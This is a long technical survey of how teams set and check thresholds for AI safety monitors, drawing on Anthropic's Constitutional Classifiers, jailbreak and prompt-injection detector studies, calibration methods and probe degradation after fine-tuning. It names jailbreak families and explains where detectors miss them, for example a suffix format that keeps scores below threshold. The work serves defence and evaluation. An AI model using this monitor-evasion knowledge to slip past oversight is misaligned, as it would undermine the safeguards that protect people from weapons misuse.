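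A team also has to finalize the scorer before drawing the setting sample. If it tries twenty monitors on the same sample and keeps the best one, the stated confidence no longer applies to it. Gao makes a similar point about repeated redeployment, where each new threshold has its own 5% chance of being bad. Some methods relax the assumption of stable traffic, but they need a supply of labels to keep updating the threshold.

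### Limiting misses

Limiting false alarms does not limit how many harmful outputs a monitor misses. A monitor that gave every output a random score could meet a 1% false-positive limit, but it would catch only 1% of harmful outputs. Calculating the threshold requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful, so the method works even for detectors designed without any harmful examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors that learn what safe inputs look like inside a model and give high scores to unusual ones. The AUROC of one version ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 across six models, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled harmful data. Both can have the same false-positive guarantee, but their recall may differ greatly at strict limits.

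Schirmer and colleagues also used their two methods to limit misses. They took harmful sequences instead of harmless ones, counted how many failed to trigger an alarm, and picked the highest threshold that kept the corrected share of misses within the limit. On MATH, this kept misses within the limits for both Claude and Mistral. When the limit was low, the false-alarm rate was high, especially for Claude. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models with such a guarantee, though Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses in their test would control misses instead of false alarms.

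A single threshold may not satisfy the limits on both false positives and recall. In the simulated data of Tong and colleagues, keeping false positives to 5% requires a threshold of at least 1.64, while a recall of 95% requires one no higher than 0.36. At 0.36, the classifier flags 36% of the items it should not flag. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, so the team needs a better scorer or a second check on the flagged items.

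Harmful examples are also much harder to collect. The minimum sample sizes are the same as before, so a guarantee of 95% recall with 95% confidence needs at least 59 independent harmful sequences. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 590,000 random outputs to find that many. Teams are likely to use invented attacks or known past cases instead, and a guarantee based on those applies to future attacks only if the attackers behave the same way.

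## Constitutional Classifiers: a threshold set by a limit on refusals

Anthropic runs monitors called Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has set their thresholds by limiting how many ordinary requests they may refuse. This works like a limit on false positives, but without a confidence bound. Anthropic has published what share of real queries the monitors refused and how often paid attackers got past them, so readers can follow the thresholds from selection to deployment.

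Constitutional Classifiers are named after the constitution that Anthropic writes for them, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. Language models use this list to generate the harmless and harmful examples that the classifiers are trained on. The main threat is jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the questions that someone building a weapon would need answered.

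### The version of 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output, each with its own threshold. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a test set while staying within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations, and the false-positive rate on single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of mostly harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals could rise by at most five percentage points.

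On 5,000 conversations from Claude users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that this increase was not statistically significant. Some users would have been wrongly refused much more often than average, since the false-positive rate was 26% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

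The best-known test of the 2025 work used a much stricter prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic. An estimated 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 active participants produced no universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence about any system people could use, because a monitor that refuses nearly half of all traffic catches attacks easily. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants later did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

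### Why two stages need two thresholds

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems, starting with a new implementation of the 2025 design. Their next system replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the conversation that led to it. This took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse.

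The two stages have different thresholds because their mistakes have different consequences. When the first stage flags a harmless exchange, Anthropic pays to run the large classifier, but the user sees no refusal. When the first stage passes a harmful exchange, the large classifier never checks it. In the cost rule $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, $C_{FP}$ is therefore close to zero for the first stage, so its threshold should be very low. A false alarm at the second stage means refusing a legitimate request, so that threshold should be much higher.

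Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the vast majority of attacks from their internal testing exceeded it. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that the large classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

Let $R_1$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and $R_2$ the share of those escalated exchanges that the second stage flags. The recall of the whole system is

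$$R = R_1 \times R_2 \le R_1.$$

If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, total recall is 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise recall only to 95%, because the first stage doesn't escalate the other 5%. First-stage recall, $R_1$, is also uncertain for new kinds of attack.

False-positive rates multiply in the same way, so a cascade can refuse fewer harmless requests than its large classifier would alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that some cascades slightly outperformed the strongest classifier alone. They think the two models made different mistakes, so the weaker one passed harmless requests that the stronger one would have flagged. They warn that this advantage, measured on a fixed test set, may disappear when attackers search for prompts that the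 weaker model passes.

The cost of a cascade is $c_1 + f c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of traffic escalated. Here the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and $f$ was about 0.1, so the total was about $0.43\,c_2$. The small classifier accounted for 77% of this total because it had to read all the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share.

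### The system of January 2026

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses the internal activations Claude already computes for each token as it generates a reply. The probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with the open model Gemma 3 27B. A probe on all its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

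Because the probe scores every token, one odd token could raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in operation.

The training labels applied to whole exchanges, which created another problem. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared beginning towards a 50% chance of harm. The team weighted each token in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$. Tokens with low scores then have little effect on training, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

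The attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4% on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 on this measure but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test counted an attack as stopped if an alarm came at any point in the reply, so it may overstate the protection when alarms come late.

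In the deployed design, an exchange whose probe score passes the first threshold goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Both scores are logits, meaning the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. The system refuses if the combined score passes a second threshold, so the probe still influences the verdict after it has escalated an exchange. Suppose that the second threshold were 2. If the probe's score were 1, the classifier's score would have to exceed 3.2 for a refusal. If the probe's score were 3, a classifier score above 0.8 would be enough. (The paper gives the weights but not the thresholds.)

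Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, their rankings agreed less than the rankings of two separate classifiers. In that experiment, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same attacks they used to measure success, which biases the result upward, but equal weights did almost as well.

### From the setting sample to live traffic

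| System | Extra compute, with the 2025 design as 100 | Queries refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first three rates come from each system's first week on live traffic. All three systems had a threshold based on flagging 0.1% of WildChat, or 1,000 queries per million, but in production they refused about 730, 380 and 360 per million. Users got fewer refusals as a result, but if Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of real queries, it could have lowered the thresholds and caught at least as many attacks.

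No single correction factor would have fixed this, because the first two systems had the same target on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as many live queries as the other. Traffic may have differed between their first weeks, so the classifiers may not explain the whole gap. Part of the two-stage cascade's shortfall came from its design, because the 0.1% applied to the large classifier alone and a first stage can only remove flags.

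Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system by shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording the monitor's decisions on real queries without acting on them. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the full system flagged about 500, so the second stage cleared 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. Because the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates only 5.5% of queries, the system uses about $0.055\,c_2$ in compute, an eighth of the earlier cascade's $0.43\,c_2$.

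Shadow deployment lets a company estimate how many people a threshold would inconvenience before enforcing it. However, it doesn't show how users would react to being blocked. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request several times, which would add flagged queries, and an attacker learns nothing from a monitor that never blocks.

A shadow run does not test the blocking step either. During the 2025 attack programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues at first thought the result might be a universal jailbreak.

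Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% is a rise in refusals per conversation, measured on a sample of 5,000 for a system that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is a share of queries over a month. Compared with the 2025 design's production rate of 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system also flagged more queries than the two systems before it, and its clearest improvement is its lower cost.

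### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi R + (1-\pi)F.$$

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. If 10 of the million queries were harmful and the system caught 9, the other 491 flags would be false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.049%. If 400 were harmful and it caught 360, the other 140 flags would be false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.014%. Distinguishing these cases requires reviewing the flagged queries.

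The flag rate limits the false positive rate. Since $\pi R$ cannot be negative, $F$ is at most the flag rate divided by $1-\pi$, which is barely above 0.05% when harm is rare. A limit on total refusals therefore protects harmless users as a group, and an operator can check it without labelling anything. However, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.038% between the first two systems, which could reflect fewer false alarms, fewer catches or different traffic, and Anthropic's evidence about catches comes from attackers it paid.

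### Counting successful attacks

For each system, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get Claude to answer eight forbidden questions. The largest payment was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Language models graded the answers.

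The intervals below treat each vulnerability as a rare, independent event (a Poisson count).

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

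Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust of the four, but the vulnerability counts are too small to show this. If the final system were as easy to break as the exchange classifier, which had 8.8 vulnerabilities per million queries, attackers would still have had a 48% chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries.

The improvement from separate classifiers to the exchange classifier is also uncertain. If the two were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The same calculation gives 11% for the two-stage cascade and 15% for the final system, each compared with the separate classifiers. For the exchange classifier, the data are consistent with anything from a 19-fold improvement over the separate classifiers to being twice as easy to break.

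Pooling the three later systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million, compared with 18.7 per million for the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally easy to break, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4.5% of the time. All three later systems read outputs in context, so this is some evidence that context helps, but there is almost no evidence for ranking the three against each other.

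Even this evidence depends on the campaigns being comparable, but for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with grading guides. The systems also guarded different Claude models. One skilled person may find several related vulnerabilities, which would make the true intervals wider than those in the table.

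Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for other purposes. Because this filter depends on the monitor being tested, it would also leave out the queries of an attacker whom the monitor rarely caught.

Results from a bounty programme are weak evidence about attackers who did not take part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, meaning a single jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. With no successes in 569,000 queries, the 95% upper limit on the success rate for such participants is about 5 per million queries. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. No bounty participant found one for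 the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, even when the answers needed only half as much detail. However, this test had only 198,000 queries, which gives an upper limit of about 15 per million, so the absence of a success is less reassuring than it was for the cascade.

### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI also uses a first tier that needs little compute and a second that needs more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether the content is related to biology, while Anthropic's detects signs of an attack. People can agree more easily on whether content is about biology than on whether it is dangerous, so the first threshold should be simpler to set and check. But a topic filter escalates many ordinary biology questions, and the second tier's workload grows whenever users ask more of them. As in Anthropic's cascade, the first tier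 limits recall, because a harmful request that it does not classify as biology never reaches the second.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why a company should test such monitors separately from the model they guard. SecureBio, an outside testing group, received versions of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. An early version with the biology classifiers off rarely refused these requests, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

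The complete system's refusals looked the same before and after the fix, although the model on its own had gone from refusing almost none of the requests to refusing all of them. A team that tested only the complete system would have missed the model's weakness. The benchmark covers only refusals of one kind of harmful request, so it does not measure the monitors' precision, which also depends on how many legitimate biology questions they block.

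## Jailbreak detectors moved from curated prompts to real users

Anthropic's thresholds, set on WildChat conversations, flagged fewer live queries than planned. Thresholds set on curated test prompts tend to flag more than planned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran jailbreak detectors on prompts from real chatbot users, using thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

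Tehabsim and colleagues tested five detectors on the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of published jailbreaks. Four of the detectors use signals from inside a language model. MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics), HiddenDetect and a linear probe use the model's activations. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure", computes how training on that pair would change the model's weights, and compares that change with those for known unsafe prompts. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that flags prompts containing stretches of improbable text.

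These detectors score the user's prompt before the model answers, so the model may still refuse an attack they miss. Recall here is the share of attack prompts flagged, not the share of harm prevented.

What Tehabsim and colleagues call "reference data" are training examples, so the detectors need no correct answer to compare with. MTK, for instance, has 800 harmless and 800 malicious example prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and computes the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

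$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious examples closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. An anomaly detector then scores how unusual the ranks are across the layers.

### False positives on real prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On Llama-2, MTK's false-positive rate on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. Most false-positive rates were far higher on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which collects prompts from real users.

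| Detector | False-positive rate on ToxicChat, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% |

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

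A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. As a control, they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat. This gave a lower false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts than the Dolly threshold did. Because the sample size was the same, the difference came from the source of the prompts.

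A threshold set on Dolly prompts is too low for real users' prompts, which get higher scores. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason may be that their training examples include other Dolly prompts. But windowed perplexity has no such examples and still flagged at least 12% of ToxicChat, so this cannot be the full explanation. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little, so a few suspicious prompts were not responsible either. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

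The gap can be much larger for whole conversations. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to groups of three user turns and took the highest score in each conversation. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of harmless conversations written by an AI model flagged 90.9% of harmless WildChat conversations. The WildChat conversations were longer, which gave them more chances to produce a high score. But when Sheta and colleagues gave each conversation a single score for all the user's turns together, the rate still rose from 15.3% for the AI-written conversations to 90.7% for WildChat.

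Detectors for AI agents can mistake routine, harmless text for attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors, which screen the text that an agent's tools return for planted instructions. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo and 67% on a customer-service benchmark. Another detector, PIGuard, scored a message confirming a password update 1.00. Both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged under 1% of the tool outputs on each benchmark, so the problem is avoidable.

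### The price of resetting the threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds on about 1,000 real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, depending on the model. Recall, averaged over the twelve attack families, also fell, as the linear probe's results show.

| Model | False-positive rate, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
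|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The high recall under the Dolly thresholds therefore depended on a false-positive rate two to four times the intended rate. A developer who measured false positives on Dolly and recall on attacks would have reported a pair of rates that no threshold could achieve on real traffic.

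The averages also hide large differences between attacks. These are MTK's recall figures for five of the twelve families, with the ToxicChat threshold.

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA: a fixed template with an odd string of text at the end | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu: the request translated into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN: evolved jailbreak templates | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
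| DrAttack: the request split into parts | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR: prompts refined by an attacking model | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

An attacker needs only one attack family that works, so the average detection rate is a poor measure of protection. On Llama-3, someone who copied the published SAA prompts would almost never trigger MTK, even though it catches three quarters of attacks on average. The 100% detection rate for SAA on Mistral also varies with the random seed, which changes the training examples among other things. Across 50 seeds, the median was 30%.

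In some cases, no threshold works well. Sheta and colleagues generated conversations with Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. GradSafe, again using groups of three turns, had an AUROC of 0.31 when comparing the successful attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations, which means the attacks usually scored lower. The overlap in scores can also be confined to difficult harmless prompts. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one prompt-injection detector ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly overall. Yet even with a threshold chosen using the test labels, catching at least half the attacks meant flagging at least 15.5% of the difficult harmless prompts.

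### When a whole family has nearly the same score

MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts on Llama-2 at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. With 500 harmless prompts and 500 SAA prompts, the higher rate means 11 more false alarms and 443 more catches.

This happens because the SAA scores are bunched just below the threshold. The prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the string at the end, so MTK gives them similar scores. Tehabsim and colleagues also put 850 different harmful requests into the SAA format. Recall on Llama-2 was still only 11.2%, but it rose to 93.5% when they removed the final string, so MTK had missed most of the requests because of the format.

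The problem doesn't show in the AUROC, which was 0.942 for SAA on Llama-2, about the same as for the earlier example monitor that catches nothing at a false-positive rate under 5%. If harmless and attack scores had been normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would have meant recall of about 73% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%.

When a jailbreak family's scores cluster near the threshold, recall at that threshold depends largely on which harmless prompts were used to set it. Another sample could have moved the threshold to the other side of much of the cluster. Reporting recall over a range of false-positive rates around the target is more informative.

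Recall is lower still at a 1% target, where no detector that used model internals averaged more than 41.6% over the twelve families on any model. The probe on Llama-3 reached 41.6%, with an AUROC of 0.938. MTK on Llama-3 had a higher AUROC, 0.962, and higher recall at the 5% target, but its recall at the 1% target was only 17.4%. Choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore have selected the worse detector for a 1% target.

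Windowed perplexity had an average AUROC below 0.6 on every model, yet at the 1% setting it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, because the strings at the end of those prompts are so improbable. Each internal detector caught less than 10% of SAA prompts at that setting. A narrow detector can therefore be a useful addition to a general one, but their combined false alarms would have to fit within the same limit.

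Training a detector on the attacks it misses can lower its recall on other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious examples with SAA-like prompts and reset the threshold each time. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall fell from 43.8% to 32.4% on SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% on the other families. Replacing the same examples with ordinary malicious prompts left SAA recall on Llama-3 at 0.2%, so the SAA-like content caused the improvement there. After any such change, a team has to measure recall again for every attack family.

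All these attacks were published prompts that nobody had tuned against the detectors, so the recall figures are probably optimistic for determined attackers.

### Whether better score calibration helps

Guard models' scores are far from calibrated across all kinds of traffic. A score of 0.9 doesn't reliably mean a 90% chance of harm, so an operator can't assume that the same threshold will work everywhere. Liu and colleagues found that on jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9%, even though its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 92.8%.

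The usual repair is temperature scaling. If $z$ is the logarithm of the odds of harm according to the model, the corrected probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}},$$

where the developer fits one number, the temperature $T$, on labelled examples. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. With $T = 8$, a log-odds of 6 becomes 0.75, so a probability of 99.8% becomes 68%.

Dividing every $z$ by the same positive number $T$ doesn't change their order, so a threshold at log-odds $t$ before the correction flags the same items as a threshold at $t/T$ after it. If the operator keeps the old probability threshold, the verdicts may change, but the operator could have got the new verdicts by moving the threshold on the original scores.

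*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No verdict changed at the 50% threshold, because temperature scaling doesn't move probabilities across 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items. Temperature scaling does help operators use the cost rule, which needs probabilities. But half of Hu's items were harmful, so the corrected probabilities would be much too high for a service where harm is rare.

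Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard model an empty or meaningless input, treats any lean towards "safe" or "unsafe" as bias, and corrects the model's other scores for it. For a model with two possible verdicts, this subtracts the same constant from every log-odds score, which has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold.

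A detector can also have a low overall calibration error but be badly calibrated on attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model on 60 documents with harmful planted instructions and 778 harmless documents. The calibration error was 0.06 overall and 0.91 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up only 7% of the documents, so even an error of 0.91 on each would add only about 0.065 to the overall error.

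The same badly calibrated scores were still of some use with a suitable threshold. Biswas had set the threshold at 0.004 so that the model flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in another collection. At that threshold, it caught 47 of the 60 attacks but also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. It flagged 19% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as those used to override instructions.

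At the default threshold of 0.5, a guard model can have a lower F1 score than one that ranks prompts less well. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the largest Qwen3Guard model ranked ToxicChat prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces, but its F1 score at 0.5 was 69%, compared with 78% for LLaDA-Guard. An operator with labelled examples from the intended traffic might be able to reverse that result by moving Qwen3Guard's threshold, without any recalibration.

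Calibration matters more directly when a guard model decides which cases to leave to people. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to judge the same safety problem in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation or the log of an agent's actions. The model decides a case if its confidence in either verdict passes a threshold, and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. They chose the threshold on development data so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases.

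They also trained a baseline without the training penalty for unjustified confidence. On three new benchmarks, the share of cases this baseline decided fell to between 34% and 42%, while the full model decided 73% to 78%. Reviewers who expected at most 20% of cases would have received about 60% from the baseline.

Temperature scaling could not have prevented the baseline's drop. It preserves the order of the confidence values, so choosing the threshold again on the same development data would have selected the same cases. The fitted temperature also carried over poorly, leaving calibration errors of 12% to 22% on the new benchmarks, compared with 6% to 10% for the full model. The extra training could do more because it changed the model and therefore the order of the cases.

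The full model's automatic decisions had lower F1 scores than the baseline's (67% to 82%, compared with 80% to 88%), partly because it decided many more cases, including harder ones. The figures therefore do not show which model's confidence scores better predict its mistakes. An operator who only needs to keep the reviewers' workload at 20% can reset the confidence threshold using current traffic without labels. Estimating how many automatic decisions are wrong still requires labelling a sample of them.

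## Probes and scoring services after an update

An update can also make a fixed threshold unreliable, even if the users stay the same. An activation probe reads the activations of the model it monitors, so new weights can change the score for the same prompt. A company that uses an outside scoring service has a similar problem when the provider replaces the model behind it.

### When the monitored model changes

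In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse.

Duan tested twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The other seven were fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. All seven used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One of them, QLoRA, adds these weights to a model that is already quantized. Duan used probes at six depths, with five training samples for each, and made 2,520 comparisons of AUROC before and after an update.

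Quantization did little harm to the probes. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons, and no probe ended below 0.70, below which Duan considers a probe unusable. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43% of comparisons for LoRA and 54% for QLoRA, and 14% of probes became unusable. Merging the added weights into the model made almost no difference.

The 2,520 comparisons provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the five probes at each depth shared most of their training data and the merged and unmerged versions of LoRA were nearly duplicates. Still, the difference between quantization and fine-tuning was very large and appeared in both models.

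The probes also differed greatly from each other. The changes below are medians over all the updates.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Comparisons with an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
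| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The probe for high-stakes situations lost little AUROC but lost the most recall at the strict setting. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the one or two that score highest. The figures may also understate the effect of fine-tuning, since a third of the comparisons behind each median are quantization updates.

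Recall at a 1% false-positive rate normally means recall at the threshold that gives that rate on the current scores, so the losses in the table are those that remain after a team resets its threshold. Duan doesn't report the error rates at the old threshold, which could be quite different. For example, if fine-tuning raised every score, recall and false alarms at the old threshold would both increase.

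Most of these probes read the end of the user's prompt. In a smaller test with twelve comparisons, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030. Output monitors may therefore need even more care after fine-tuning than prompt monitors.

### Realigning the activations

A probe can fail after an update because the model no longer represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, or because it now represents that difference in another direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models mostly still represented the difference, but in a different direction from the one the old probes used.

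A linear probe measures how far an activation extends in one direction, so it can miss harmful items if an update changes the direction that separates them from harmless ones. As a simplified case, take the earlier bell-curve example, where the threshold flags 0.1% of harmless items, and suppose an update turns the separating direction by 60 degrees but leaves the harmless centre and the spread the same. The old probe then picks up only half of the separation, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Its AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.94, and its recall at the same threshold falls from 90% to 18%, while its false-positive rate stays at 0.1%.

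Duan's repair moves the new activations back to where the old probe expects them, and it needs no labels:

1. Collect a set of prompts that are not in the test set.
2. Run every prompt through both the old and the new model, and store the two activations from the layer that the probe reads.
3. Fit a map $A$ that turns the new activation for each prompt into an approximation of the old one.
4. In operation, apply $A$ to each new activation $a'$ and give the result to the unchanged probe $h$, so that the score is $h(Aa')$.

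The team can use one map for every probe at that layer. The repair requires the old model or activations saved from it, so the team has to prepare the repair before deleting either.

Duan tested the repair on 216 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need it, and the repair succeeded in the other 111. Success was defined leniently, as recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. The probes for personal information had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and 0.853 to 0.861 after the repair. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the gain came from pairing activations from the same prompt.

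The old threshold can still be wrong after a map repairs the AUROC, because the map can restore the order of the scores while shifting or compressing them. Suppose the map recovers the original order but shrinks every score in the bell-curve example by 10%. The threshold of 3.09 now acts like a threshold of 3.43 on the old scale. The AUROC stays at 0.999, but the false-positive rate falls from 0.1% to 0.03% and recall falls from 90% to 83%. Some compression is plausible, because a least-squares map tends to produce values that vary less than the ones it approximates.

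Duan judged the repairs only by AUROC, which doesn't show how close the old thresholds came to their earlier error rates. A team can fairly easily check false positives and reset the threshold by scoring known harmless examples with the repaired probe.

### Probes that move between models

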